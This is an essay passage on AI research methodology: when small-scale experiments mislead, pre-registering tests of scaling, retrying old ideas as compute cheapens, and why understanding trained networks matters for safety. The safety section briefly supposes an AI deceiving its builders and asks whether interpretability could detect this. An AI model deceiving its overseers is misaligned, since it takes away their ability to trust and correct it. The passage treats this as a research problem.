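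Comparisons at small scale can mislead, but distrusting all of them would be expensive. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI used fairly small models to work out how developers should spend a larger computing budget. They recommended putting most of it into bigger networks and relatively little into more text. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that the two should grow equally, and Gundlach and colleagues credit this rebalancing with a 3.7-fold gain. Doubting the small-model results would have saved developers a lot of money. However, Gundlach and colleagues also found that most changes to the transformer since 2017 helped about equally at every size they tried. A laboratory that distrusted small experiments on those changes would have paid for large ones and learned the same thing. Testing a method at three or four small sizes to see whether its advantage is growing is cheaper, although even a clear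 trend may not continue.

Researchers benefit from writing down in advance what would change their minds. Branwen describes GPT-3, which was over a hundred times the size of GPT-2, as the crucial test of whether scaling worked. If scaling did not work, GPT-3 should have been unimpressive. When the results came out in 2020, he concluded that Legg, Moravec and Kurzweil had been right, while others complained that GPT-3 did not even set records on standard tests. A sceptic who had committed to the same test beforehand would have found it harder to look for a different one afterwards.

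But people can choose a bad test. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. Anyone using that test would have had to declare a chess program AGI in 1997. A test is safer if it covers many unrelated tasks, since a program is less likely to pass it by a trick that works on only one.

Old ideas are worth trying again as computing gets cheaper. Residual networks worked when researchers first published them in 1988, but only at a scale too small to matter. If the computing a dollar could buy doubled every 18 months, the same experiment was about 260,000 times cheaper by 2015. Someone who repeated it each time the price fell tenfold would have made five further attempts, and the later ones would have had a fair chance of success before 2015.

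Old ideas can also remain disappointing when retried with more computing power. In 2017 groups at OpenAI and Uber used large numbers of processors to train neural networks with evolutionary methods, which had been popular in the early 1990s. The results on video games were surprisingly good, but developers still train the leading models with gradient descent, which follows the slope of the error. Repeating an old experiment costs little enough that a laboratory can afford many such failures, but staking an organisation on one old idea is much riskier.

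These rules are most useful as questions to ask before starting a project. Nobody has counted how often they give the right answer.

### Understanding for the sake of safety

A defender of the Singularity Institute can reply that all of this concerns which methods work, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a system that its builders could safely switch on. Chemists sometimes find an effective drug by trial and error but still have good reason to ask how it works, because it may harm patients unlike those it was tested on. A network can likewise outperform every theory-led design and still be too poorly understood to trust, so its success does not refute someone who wanted understanding for safety's sake. Even Sutton, who was talking about science and not safety, complained to Patel that language models are "so uncontrolled, so unknown", because nobody can tell what they had already seen in training.

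This reply is correct, but it supports only the aim, not the forecast that AGI would come from a theory. It gives little support to a plan whose benefits depended on that forecast. If the first AGI is a trained network, people who want to understand it will have to study trained networks.

Sutton's view of minds suggests that nobody will ever fully describe what a capable network has learned, since it may be too complex. The builders of an AI may not need a full description, just as Yudkowsky's bridge builder did not need to understand every possible structure. They might establish a few important facts about the AI, such as whether it is deceiving them, without explaining everything it does. Nobody has yet shown that this is possible for a system much more capable than its builders.

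The rule about a thousand times the computing applies here too. A researcher who examines a network's units by hand will fall further behind as networks grow. A method in which computers do most of the examining could keep up, if people have a way to check the computers' work.
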